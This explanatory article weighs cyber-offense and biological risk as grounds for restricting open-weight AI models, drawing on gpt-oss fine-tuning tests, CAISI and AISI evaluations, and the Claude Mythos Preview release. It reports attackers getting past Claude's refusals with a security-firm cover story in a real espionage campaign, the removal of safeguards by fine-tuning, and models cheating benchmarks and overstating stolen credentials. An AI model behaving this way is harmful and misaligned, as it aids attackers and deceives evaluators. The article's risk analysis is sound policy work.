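# Cyber Offense and Biology as Reasons to Restrict Open-Weight AI Models, 2025–2026

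## Why releasing model weights is argued over

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. People can use a closed model only through an interface its developer controls, such as a chat website. Meta's Llama models, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b are open-weight, while Anthropic's Claude models are closed.

People have argued over whether developers should publish the weights of their most capable models since 2019, when OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages between February and November, largely because it worried about mass-produced disinformation. By 2023 the most serious objection to open release was that it might help someone make a biological weapon. Since 2025 critics have increasingly raised a second objection, that models can find and exploit software flaws with little human help, and that publishing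 such a model gives every attacker this ability at once.

### What a developer gives up

Weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that training sets and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with the weights file and enough computing power can run the model without asking permission. Developers who release weights rarely release the training data, so specialists mostly avoid calling these models "open source".

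A company that keeps a model's weights private can monitor for misuse, ban accounts, filter inputs and outputs, and take the model offline. These measures all depend on users reaching the model through an interface the company controls. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compare two OpenAI models. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than 3 million times a month.

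Filters are the easiest safeguard to remove. A developer can publish them with the weights, but a user who runs the model on their own computer can leave them out. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests works slightly better, but a user can undo it by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on new examples. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a small number of harmful examples is enough, and that a user can prompt the model to generate them. Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, co-wrote the framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI. People who lack the skill to remove the safeguards can download a model from which a more competent team has already stripped them. According to Casper and colleagues, thousands of such text models already exist.

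Open and closed models differ less sharply than they seem to. People "jailbreak" closed models with cleverly worded prompts, and some developers of closed models sell fine-tuning services that can weaken a model's refusals. The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, which is why Tse and colleagues expect well-resourced actors to account for most of the added danger at the frontier. Some users rent access to open-weight models from hosting companies. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, point out that these companies know which models they run and could do some monitoring for the developer.

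A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time, but it can't reverse the release. It can ask distribution sites to delete the files, but copies that others have already downloaded will remain. Meta offered its first LLaMA model in March 2023 only to researchers who accepted a non-commercial licence, and the weights quickly leaked. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, gives the example of Mixtral 8x7b, which the French company Mistral published over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central point of control.

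### What users gain

Releasing the weights shifts control from the developer to the user, and most of the benefits follow from that. A hospital or a bank can run the model on its own machines without ever sending patient or client records to a vendor. Programmers can adapt it to languages that big companies neglect. Researchers who study how models work internally need the weights, and those who want to repeat an old experiment need a model that its developer cannot retire. Anyone who builds on a released model also avoids the cost of training it, which Kapoor and colleagues estimated would have been around $6 million for the Llama 2 family at February 2024 cloud prices.

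Open weights let security teams inspect a model, adapt it and run it on their own infrastructure to look for flaws in their software or respond to a break-in, without depending on a few closed providers. Advocates of restriction worry about the same ability that makes these models useful for defense.

It is hard to say how large the benefits of openness are. *Beyond the binary*, a 2025 report by the European think tank CFG, mostly infers them from studies of open science and open-source software, because few studies measure the economic effect of advanced open-weight models themselves. Kapoor and colleagues made a similar complaint in 2024 about the claimed gains in competition. The evidence is therefore usually incomplete for the benefits of openness as well as for its harms.

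### Marginal risk

Much of the disagreement is about what to compare a release with. An open-weight model that explains how a virus spreads adds little if an encyclopedia explains it equally well. Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what existing models, tools and information make possible. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues published the most influential version of this idea, a six-step framework adapted from threat modelling in computer security. They applied it to one cyber threat, automated vulnerability detection, which is the use of software to find flaws in other software.

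1. *Identify the threat.* Say what the misuse is, how someone would carry it out, and who. Here the actors ranged from lone hackers to state-backed groups.
2. *Describe the existing risk without open models.* Attackers already had "fuzzers", which feed a program malformed input until it breaks, and Metasploit, a free toolkit for penetration testing.
3. *Describe the existing defences.* Defenders could run the same tools on their own code first, pay outsiders for reporting bugs, and layer their protections so that one flaw does not open everything.
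4. *Look for evidence of marginal risk.* The authors knew of no case in which malicious users had succeeded in automating vulnerability detection with an open model. They also doubted that a closed model would have stopped them, since looking for bugs is ordinary work for a programmer and the provider has to guess at intent.
5. *Ask how easily society could defend against the new risk.* Google's security team had already used language models to widen the reach of its own fuzzing tool.
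6. *State the uncertainties and assumptions.* Defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would invest in using them, and the balance between attack and defence would not shift dramatically as models improved.

The paper concluded that the marginal risk was low. In its illustration, ChatGPT and the open-weight Llama 2 both spotted a recently disclosed flaw in the same short piece of code from Zephyr, an operating system for small devices. This supports the claim that an open model added little risk beyond that of a closed model at the time. It is much weaker evidence about finding an unknown flaw in a million lines of code, which neither model had to do.

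For biology, Kapoor and colleagues graded a 2023 paper by Gopal and colleagues instead of running their own analysis. Gopal's paper had argued that open weights could help untrained individuals obtain pandemic pathogens. It defined the threat clearly and discussed some existing defences, but did not compare the model's help with what a web search offers or examine how well closed models' safeguards would have worked. In a summary published by Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, Kapoor and colleagues used an MIT biology study as a "cautionary tale" about the same omission. Their finding was that nobody had shown an added biological risk, which is a weaker claim than that the risk was low. They did lean towards doubt, citing two early trials in which language models gave no significant advantage over the internet.

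This view dates from early 2024, and others shared it. In July 2024, NTIA concluded that there was not enough evidence to establish either that restrictions on open weights were warranted or that they never would be. It found that no model at the time, open or closed, gave people uplift (a measured improvement in performing a harmful task) towards chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons beyond what the internet offered. It called the marginal cyber risk unclear.

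The cyber verdict depends mostly on the sixth step. As the framework states, the earlier steps have to be redone if models become much better at finding flaws or if attackers get the best models as early as defenders do.

Marginal risk is an awkward guide to policy for two reasons. NTIA observed that evidence strong enough to justify restricting a model may appear only after somebody has released it. The baseline also shifts with each release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that small increases in risk can accumulate into a large one. A developer who compares each release only with the previous one may never find one that fails. NTIA tried to prevent this reading of marginal risk by insisting that the existence of one unsafe system does not make it wise to distribute another.

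The comparison also comes out differently for different groups. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, expresses this as a formula. Suppose a released model is worth *q* to a group that, without the release, would find an adequate substitute at a rate of λ per year. The chance that the group still has no substitute after *t* years is e^(−λt), so the release adds *q*e^(−λt) to what the group could be expected to have by then. With Commey's baseline rates of 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, release adds about 39 per cent of *q* for the adversaries after one year and about 50 per cent for the defenders. An opportunist with no other route gains nearly all of *q*. These rates are assumptions, and the formula leaves out how much damage each group does with what it gains, so the formula is not enough to decide whether to release a model. It does show that marginal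 risk varies by group, which makes "the" marginal risk of a model a slightly misleading phrase. The question of who gains most became a public dispute in July 2026.

### Why biology came first

Biology was the main argument for restriction before 2025 because a pathogen that spreads from person to person could kill millions, and a vaccine takes months at best to develop and distribute, while a software company can often ship a fix within days. Few people have the training to make such a pathogen, so a model that enabled even slightly more people to do it might matter a great deal. Cyberattackers, by contrast, were already numerous and well supplied. NTIA noted that tools and exploits had been reaching less capable attackers for years, and that AI models might merely continue the trend. Sceptics of the biological argument replied that someone who knows how to make an agent still has to obtain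 materials and equipment and do the physical work. This gave reason to doubt that an attack was likely, but did little to reduce the harm one could cause. Because a release can't be undone, many people thought the potential harm was enough to justify restriction.

### How a cyberattack runs

An attack on software usually starts with a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone make the software do what it should not. The Zephyr bug is a common type, in which the program copies incoming data into a reserved stretch of memory without checking that it fits, and any excess overwrites adjacent memory. Attackers and defenders look for such flaws in much the same way, by reading code or by fuzzing. Defenders have to worry about every flaw because one good one can be enough for an attacker.

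Before a flaw can be used in an attack, somebody has to build an exploit, which is working code or a procedure that takes advantage of the flaw. Making a program crash may be easy, but it generally takes much more skill to control the failure so that the program reliably does what the attacker wants despite the protections built into modern systems.

The attacker then has to find a reachable system that runs the flawed version and whose owner has not installed the fix. A successful exploit often gives the attacker only limited rights on one machine. To get at valuable data or controls, the attacker may have to collect passwords, gain higher privileges and move from machine to machine, and each step gives defenders another chance to notice. Some attackers trick an employee into giving up a login instead of exploiting a software flaw. In 2024 NTIA thought that, in the near term, open-weight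 models might help attackers most with this sort of deception.

How much a piece of evidence shows depends on which of these stages it covers. A narrow cyber task tests one security skill in isolation, while a cyber range is a simulated network on which a model must carry out an attack from start to finish. Tests of knowledge are less demanding than either. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) emphasised a result from the US research organisation MITRE, in which DeepSeek-R1 correctly answered over 90 per cent of a set of multiple-choice questions on offensive cyber operations. That is a lot of knowledge for a downloadable model, but it does not show that the model can break into a system, and De Gregorio granted that fully automated discovery of "zero-days", flaws still unknown to the software's maker, remained difficult. The reassuring 2024 assessment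 by Kapoor and colleagues was also narrow, as it covered the detection of vulnerabilities, and they said explicitly that the creation of malware needed a separate analysis.

### Three tests of whether cyber rivals biology

Many people now mention cyber offense and biology together, but this shows little about how much each matters to the case for restricting open-weight models. Three questions give a better idea.

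*Has cyber changed an actual release?* Evidence that it has would be a developer delaying, staging, weakening or withholding a set of weights and giving cyber capability as a reason. It also matters whether the restriction lasted. OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2 for months, found no evidence of misuse in that time, and then published them all.

One test of cyber offense and biology as reasons to restrict open weights is whether a rule or formal threshold names them. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, named both. It defined a class of "dual-use" models partly by their dangerous abilities, listing help for non-experts with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons first and automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation second. On open weights, however, the order asked only for a consultation and a report, and NTIA responded by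 recommending that the government monitor the risks. A rule therefore counts for more if crossing its threshold affects whether the weights may be released than if it only mentions the danger.

The obvious objection to the cyber argument for restricting open-weight models is that defenders need the same models and can patch the vulnerabilities they find. Advocates who answer this objection with arguments about cyber regard it as sufficient reason to restrict a release, while those who respond by bringing up pandemics are still relying on the older argument about biology.

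## OpenAI's gpt-oss release and the cyber evidence of 2025

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to estimate how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes their method, malicious fine-tuning, in which they trained the model to be as harmful as possible and then tested it. Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly reported how often a model refused unsafe requests, which is weak evidence of safety because anyone can train an open-weight model to stop refusing.

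OpenAI decides how to treat its models under its Preparedness Framework, which covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model counts as "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, towards creating a known biological threat. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, a closed product, as High in biology. It considered all its models well below High in cyber. OpenAI tested gpt-oss for biology and cyber risks but not self-improvement, because it thought the model was too far from High there for extra training to matter.

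OpenAI's researchers assumed an attacker who knows machine learning, can gather data on harmful tasks and has a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but couldn't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. To imitate this attacker, they used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a good score. In the first run, they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusals fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general ability on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

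### Fine-tuning for biology

For biology, the team trained the model to browse the web while it reasoned, because browsing had raised biology scores in OpenAI's earlier work. The training questions came from public and in-house collections, including one on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that scientists rarely write down. In early experiments, the model was furthest behind experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so the team had o3, a closed OpenAI model, insert errors into protocols from the internet and trained gpt-oss to spot them.

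They then ran four tests of their own. ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench both test whether a model can identify what has gone wrong in an experiment. For TroubleshootingBench, PhD scientists wrote up 52 protocols from their own lab work, none of which could be found online. A multiple-choice test covered tacit knowledge, and Gryphon Free Response required long answers about the stages of making a biological weapon. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk, helped to run four more tests. The team compared gpt-oss with three other open-weight models (DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking) and with a version of o3 that did not refuse. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for the SecureBio tests.

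The released model scored zero on Gryphon Free Response because it refused to answer. After fine-tuning, it scored above the expert baseline, which was only about 20 per cent. The fine-tuned version still did worse than experts at debugging protocols. It scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge but lower on the other three in-house tests, and its average across SecureBio's four tests was about the same as o3's.

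The other open models were the more useful comparison for the release decision because people could already download them. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally slightly better than the others. It was comparable to Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge, slightly better than R1-0528 on ProtocolQA and within noise of all three other models on Gryphon Free Response. Its lead was statistically significant only on TroubleshootingBench, where it was also significant before the fine-tuning. On SecureBio's tests it scored about 3 to 5 points higher than R1-0528 with a browser. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier. The small lead is probably exaggerated, since the team did no malicious fine-tuning on the other models.

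OpenAI also tried to make gpt-oss worse at dangerous biology during pre-training. It filtered hazardous material out of the data and roughly halved several biology datasets. To measure the effect of the halving, the team compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had seen the full amount, after training both not to refuse. gpt-oss was about as good at biology as its general ability would predict, which was disappointing for anyone who hoped that a modest cut in the data would make a model safe. The team also found the result somewhat reassuring, since an attacker who restored the missing biology data might not gain much. But they conceded that restoring the hazardous documents they had removed entirely could still help.

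### Fine-tuning for cyber

For cyber, the team trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are puzzles from hacking competitions in which a player breaks into a system or takes apart a file to find a hidden string, the flag. The model worked in a terminal with penetration-testing tools and could browse the web, except for sites that published solutions. The team kept the professional-level challenges for the final test and added five cyber ranges, four easy and one medium. The medium one required the model to break into an online shop by chaining an unprotected server, leaked credentials and a flaw in the site's database queries, moving between several machines.

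The training had very little effect. Scores on the professional challenges rose slightly, by less than the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. On the cyber ranges, every model, including o3, scored zero unless the team gave it hints.

Most of the improvement in biology had come from removing refusals and adding a browser, and neither helped with the cyber tasks. gpt-oss had never refused them. It didn't try to browse 74 per cent of the time, and browsing turned up something useful only 4 per cent of the time. It mostly failed because it wasted time on slow commands, mishandled its tools, or gave up on a promising approach and guessed. Wallace and colleagues put this down to a lack of general ability to complete long tasks, an ability OpenAI had already trained heavily before the experiment.

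If they were right, the low scores were less reassuring than they looked. Developers want their models to carry out long programming tasks, so they would keep improving the missing ability even if no one set out to build a hacking tool. They also couldn't remove it by leaving a few subjects out of the training data.

An attacker can simply try again, too. The team estimated how much this would help by fitting a curve to the share of professional challenges that the model solves at least once in *k* attempts:

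pass@k = 100 · (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

Here *p* is the chance of success on one attempt. The parameter α is 1 if attempts are independent and lower if a model that fails once tends to fail again for the same reason, in which case each retry adds less. By this admittedly naive estimate, the model would need 367 attempts to reach 75 per cent. Someone breaking into a live network would risk discovery long before then, unlike someone searching a private copy of open-source code for flaws. Wallace and colleagues accept that a well-resourced group might be able to make that many attempts.

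The team tried other ways to improve the model's performance, such as training it on another model's successful solutions or having it choose the best of several possible next steps. None added more than four percentage points.

### What the release decision rested on

OpenAI released the model, and Wallace and colleagues say that their results contributed to the decision. On average, the fine-tuned versions had performed below o3 in both biology and cyber, and OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High. Biological risk had also affected how OpenAI prepared the training data, but cyber risk had no comparable effect on gpt-oss.

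A worst-case estimate depends on the skill of the people trying to produce the worst case. Wallace and colleagues say another team might have got further, because their own training data contained no real-world zero-days, their tools were basic, and they did not try more elaborate "scaffolds", the software around a model that gives it tools and organises its work. There is some evidence that better scaffolds matter. In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, reported that two weeks of concentrated work on a leading model's scaffold raised its score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. AISI also found that its best scaffold reached a 25 per cent success rate with about 13 per cent of the text processing that an unoptimised one needed. AISI used a different model and different tasks from OpenAI,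 so the gains aren't directly comparable. But anyone who has downloaded gpt-oss can attach a better scaffold to it years later.

The estimate also depends on the models available in the summer of 2025, because it is relative to the risk already posed by R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The added risk was small, but small additions can accumulate, so Wallace and colleagues urged developers to consider absolute risk as well.

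The team compared gpt-oss with other open models in biology, where they found the possible small gain, but in cyber they compared it only with o3, reasoning that even the best released models were well below High. That is a sensible shortcut for judging whether gpt-oss was dangerous in absolute terms, but it leaves open how much gpt-oss added to the cyber abilities people could already download. The absence of a reported cyber gain over existing open models therefore doesn't show that there was none.

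### How the open models compared on cyber

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another government body that tests models, provided some of the missing figures. In September 2025 it published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights itself instead of using the company's service.

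Two of the benchmarks concerned cyber. Cybench consists of capture-the-flag challenges, and CVE-Bench requires the model to write an exploit for a publicly known flaw in server software. In December CAISI republished the scores alongside those of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model Moonshot had released on 6 November.

| Model | Weights | Cybench (% solved) | CVE-Bench (% solved) |
|---|---|---|---|
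| GPT-5 | Closed | 73.5 | 65.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Closed | 46.9 | 66.7 |
| gpt-oss | Open | 49.5 | 42.2 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Open | 40.0 | 50.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Open | 40.0 | 36.7 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | Open | 35.5 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Open | 16.7 | 26.7 |

The best closed model scored at least 30 points higher than the best DeepSeek model on both tests. But the open models were improving quickly. DeepSeek's Cybench score more than doubled between R1 in January and R1-0528 in May.

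The table also allows the comparison that OpenAI left out. gpt-oss beat R1-0528 by 14 points on Cybench and by 6 on CVE-Bench. It also scored slightly higher than Claude Opus 4 on Cybench. So gpt-oss may well have added to the cyber abilities of downloadable models, at least on narrow tasks, and perhaps no less than it added in biology.

These numbers support only tentative conclusions. In logs that CAISI later reviewed for cheating, its version of Cybench had 40 tasks and its version of CVE-Bench had 15, so gpt-oss's lead over R1-0528 was five or six tasks on Cybench and about one on CVE-Bench. The review found three cases in which GPT-5 had solved a Cybench task by looking up the answer online. On CVE-Bench, Claude Opus 4 and several OpenAI models sometimes got credit for producing the required effect on the server without using the flaw they were supposed to exploit. CAISI thought successful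 cheating was relatively rare on most of its benchmarks, but on tests this small a few cases can change a score noticeably.

CAISI's summary of the DeepSeek evaluation mentions no test of whether the models could help someone make biological weapons. The science benchmarks in its later table include GPQA, which has biology questions, but a high score reflects academic knowledge and is little evidence that a model could help a novice make a pathogen. The evaluation therefore can't show whether DeepSeek's models posed a greater danger in cyber offense or in biology.

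The US government also did not present the cyber results mainly as a question of misuse. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, used DeepSeek's poor showing to argue that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". A weak cyber score gives an American company a reason not to choose DeepSeek, but it is reassuring to anyone worried about what attackers can download.

CAISI also reported that R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the US reference models. This difference matters to a company that offers the model to customers, but much less to an attacker with the weights, who can train the refusals away.

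### A campaign run through a closed model

All of these tests took place in simulations. In November, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reported a case with real victims. In mid-September, the company had detected a group using its programming agent, Claude Code, to try to break into roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsors it. The company confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

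Human operators chose the targets. Their framework divided each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and assigned them to separate instances of Claude, each without the wider context. Claude's training should have led it to refuse an attack, so the operators told it that they worked for a legitimate security firm and were testing defences.

In one sequence Anthropic describes in detail, Claude scanned the target's systems, found a flaw that let an outsider make the server send requests on their behalf, wrote an exploit and checked that it would work. After a person reviewed the findings and approved the attack, Claude used the exploit to get in and began listing the internal services it could reach. Claude's part took one to four hours and the person's took two to ten minutes. In later stages, Claude collected credentials, worked out which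 systems they opened, and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. People authorised the use of the credentials and decided what data to take.

The company estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, based on the volume and rate of requests, which peaked at several operations per second. This measures how much work the model did, and an operator's ten-minute decision to go ahead with an attack may matter more than hours of scanning. Claude also claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results.

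Some security researchers outside Anthropic doubted that the campaign had been as autonomous as the company claimed, and complained that it had given them nothing to verify. The report names no victims and lists no indicators of compromise, the network addresses and file signatures that help other defenders look for the same intruder. Anthropic also uses the report to argue that Claude is crucial for cyber defence, which gives the company a commercial interest in how people read the story. The account may still be accurate, but the 80 to 90 per cent figure is best treated as the company's own estimate.

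Claude is a closed model, which makes the case awkward for both sides of the argument about open weights. The group got past Claude's refusals with a cover story, but Anthropic noticed the activity, spent ten days tracing it, banned the accounts as it found them and notified affected organisations. If the group had been running open weights on its own machines, nobody could have detected the activity or cut off access through the model. The campaign is therefore decent evidence that monitoring is worth having, though it does not show that any open-weight model of 2025 could have done the same work. Anthropic thought the techniques would spread, because the group relied mostly on standard open-source hacking tools and had built little beyond the framework that connected them.

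### Biology and cyber at the end of 2025

The UK AI Security Institute had tested models for both dangers over two years, so its trends report allows a more direct comparison. In cyber, the best models could complete half of the apprentice-level tasks, which suit someone with one to three years' experience, up from less than 9 per cent in late 2023. In 2025 the institute tested the first model that could complete at least one expert-level task, which typically requires more than ten years' experience. It estimated that the length of cyber task a model could finish unaided was doubling about every eight months. In its summary of the GTG-1002 case, Anthropic gave a doubling time of six months for cyber capabilities on its own evaluations.

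Models still struggled with long attacks. AISI published results for the first three of the nine flags in one of its cyber ranges. Models were increasingly able to capture the easiest of the three, but success on the other two remained low, even though AISI tested each flag in isolation. These results fit OpenAI's and don't contradict Anthropic's account, in which people had built a framework to coordinate the attack and approved each major step.

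The biological results were more advanced. AISI found that non-experts using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with a group using only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are not probabilities, so if one in five of the internet group had succeeded, for instance, this ratio would mean that slightly more than half of the model group did. That is still a large effect, and it provides the comparison with the internet that Kapoor and colleagues had found missing in 2024. However, writing a protocol is a long way from carrying it out. AISI added that novices with access to a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, but it gave no figures for a comparison group.

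Closed models had also become harder to misuse for biology, which gave developers more reason to keep their best models closed. AISI's testers needed 10 minutes to get past the biological safeguards of one leading system and more than 7 hours for another released six months later. Safeguards against other kinds of misuse were often much weaker, and AISI saw only limited progress in safeguarding open-weight models.

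AISI estimated that open models trailed closed ones by four to eight months. It based this range on outside data about general ability, with a broad index of benchmarks giving four months and a test of longer tasks giving eight, and did not measure the lag in cyber separately. Any such lag gives defenders time to prepare for a capability they have seen in closed models before it becomes available for download. If the range also held for cyber, people could expect an open-weight model able to do what Claude had done for GTG-1002 in the first half of 2026.

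Biology was still the stronger reason for restricting open weights at the end of 2025. Researchers had measured uplift in people, and OpenAI had treated a closed product as High for biology and changed an open model's training data because of biological risk. The case for cyber included a real attack, which the case for biology did not, but the attackers had used a closed model, and open models did well only on narrow tasks. These findings are now out of date because later models are more capable than the ones tested. In 2026 CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, and found its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, a closed model that OpenAI had released in December 2025.

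## Claude Mythos Preview and the US orders of spring 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not offer it to the public, largely because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In the announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company claimed that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

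It described three cases in which the software's maintainers had already fixed the flaws. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another had been in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without catching the problem. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, so that someone with an ordinary account could take complete control of a machine.

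Mythos Preview found unknown flaws in large programs that people had reviewed for decades, and it wrote working exploits for some of them. These tasks were much harder than the one in the reassuring 2024 assessment by Kapoor and colleagues, where ChatGPT and Llama 2 spotted a recently disclosed bug in a short piece of code. Outsiders could check the examples that had been patched. For many of the others, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint that will let it prove later what it knew in April without revealing the details now. Nobody can judge how serious a flaw is from a hash, so outsiders at first had to take Anthropic's word for the figure of "thousands".

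### Who got access, and why

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing with eleven other organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. These partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software could use Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own systems. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It wanted defenders to have a head start because, it said, at the current rate of progress "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate".

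In the model's system card, which reports Anthropic's own tests, the company wrote that it withheld the model "largely due" to its cyber skills. It thought the risk of catastrophe from novel chemical or biological weapons would remain low, with substantial uncertainty, even if it released the model to everyone. It called the risk from known weapons of this kind "very low but not negligible", given the safeguards it had in place. Cyber risk rather than biological risk had therefore changed an actual release, the reverse of what happened when OpenAI prepared gpt-oss.

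This was a closed model, though, and the judgement about known biological weapons relied on safeguards that would be lost if the weights were published. Anthropic also held the model back by choice. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, did not require the decision, according to a footnote in the system card. Anthropic hoped to offer equally capable models widely once it could detect and block their most dangerous outputs, which a developer cannot do after publishing a model's weights.

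Anthropic attributed Claude Mythos Preview's cyber abilities to its general skill at coding and reasoning. That supports the worry raised by OpenAI's gpt-oss tests, that developers who only want to make a model better at programming will also make it better at hacking.

### How the model did in independent tests

The best outside evidence from April is AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The model solved 73 per cent of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested it on "The Last Ones", a cyber range where the model must carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that the attack would take people 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next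 best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. Cooling Tower includes industrial control systems, and the earlier version had got stuck in the range's ordinary IT network.

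Ten attempts are too few to rank the models. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7 to 65 per cent, so the improvement from three to six could be luck. Luck is a much less likely explanation for two companies' models finishing an attack that no model had finished before April.

The simulated networks were easier targets than most real ones. They had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The model also started with access to the network. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself, and couldn't say how it would do against well-defended ones. But the tests may understate the danger, because AISI stopped each attempt after 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), when the model was still making progress.

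According to Epoch AI, some sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet no cyber catastrophe followed its launch. This counts against the idea that wide access to such a model leads straight to disaster, but because GPT-5.5 is closed, its launch is poor evidence about what would happen if anyone could download the weights.

### An open-weight Mythos

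The announcement also revived the case against open weights. Critics argued that within months somebody would release an open-weight model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, while much of the world's software still contained the flaws such a model could find.

Whether this is right depends on the capability lag, which is the time an open-weight model takes to match a closed one on a given test. This lag sets the preparation window, the time defenders have before the capability is available for download. Figueiredo (2026), in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*, reported on 4 June that Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, thought open models might be only five to seven months behind. On that estimate, counting from the April announcement, an open-weight equivalent would appear between September and November 2026. But Anthropic thought defending the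 world's infrastructure "might take years". Even when a model finds a flaw in an afternoon, somebody has to confirm it and write and test a fix, and then everyone who runs the software has to install it.

This argument does not depend on the risk of a pandemic. People who wanted to restrict open weights had often struggled to answer the objection that defenders can patch whatever vulnerabilities a model finds. They could now reply that the patches would come too late.

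Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who favours open models, replied the same week in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*. He compared the alarm to earlier ones in 2019, when OpenAI held back GPT-2, and 2023, when it released GPT-4. People had called open weights extremely dangerous both times, and the worry passed. He accused the critics of assuming that the gap between open and closed models would stay the same, and of turning a specific worry about cybersecurity into a general case against open models.

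The comparison with GPT-2 is weak. In *Claude Mythos*, his commentary on the system card, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI delayed GPT-2 as a general precaution, without knowing what the model might do, whereas Anthropic had specific exploits. Lambert concedes that the cyber danger is far more tangible than the hypothetical biological risks people associated with GPT-4, and that cyber abuse might be a "red line" beyond which releasing weights becomes "morally grey". The earlier false alarms show that critics of open weights have been bad at predicting when the danger would arrive, which is a good reason to demand measurements, but they are very weak evidence about a model that can do things GPT-2 and GPT-4 couldn't.

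Lambert also argues that few people could afford to run such a model, so it "won't be handing a nuke to every teenager connected to the internet." The largest open-weight models had about 1 trillion parameters, and he guesses that Mythos Preview was several times bigger. He estimates that a model with 8 trillion parameters would need roughly 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which would cost about $10,000 a day in total, but he stresses that these are rough figures.

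That is probably true of teenagers, but the sums are small for a criminal gang, let alone a state. Anthropic planned to charge Glasswing participants $25 per million tokens the model reads and $125 per million it writes. An attempt at AISI's range that used the full 100 million tokens would therefore cost $2,500 to $12,500. If three attempts in ten succeed, each completed takeover costs about $8,000 to $42,000. An attacker could expect to steal or extort more than that from a real company, although a defended network would presumably take more attempts.

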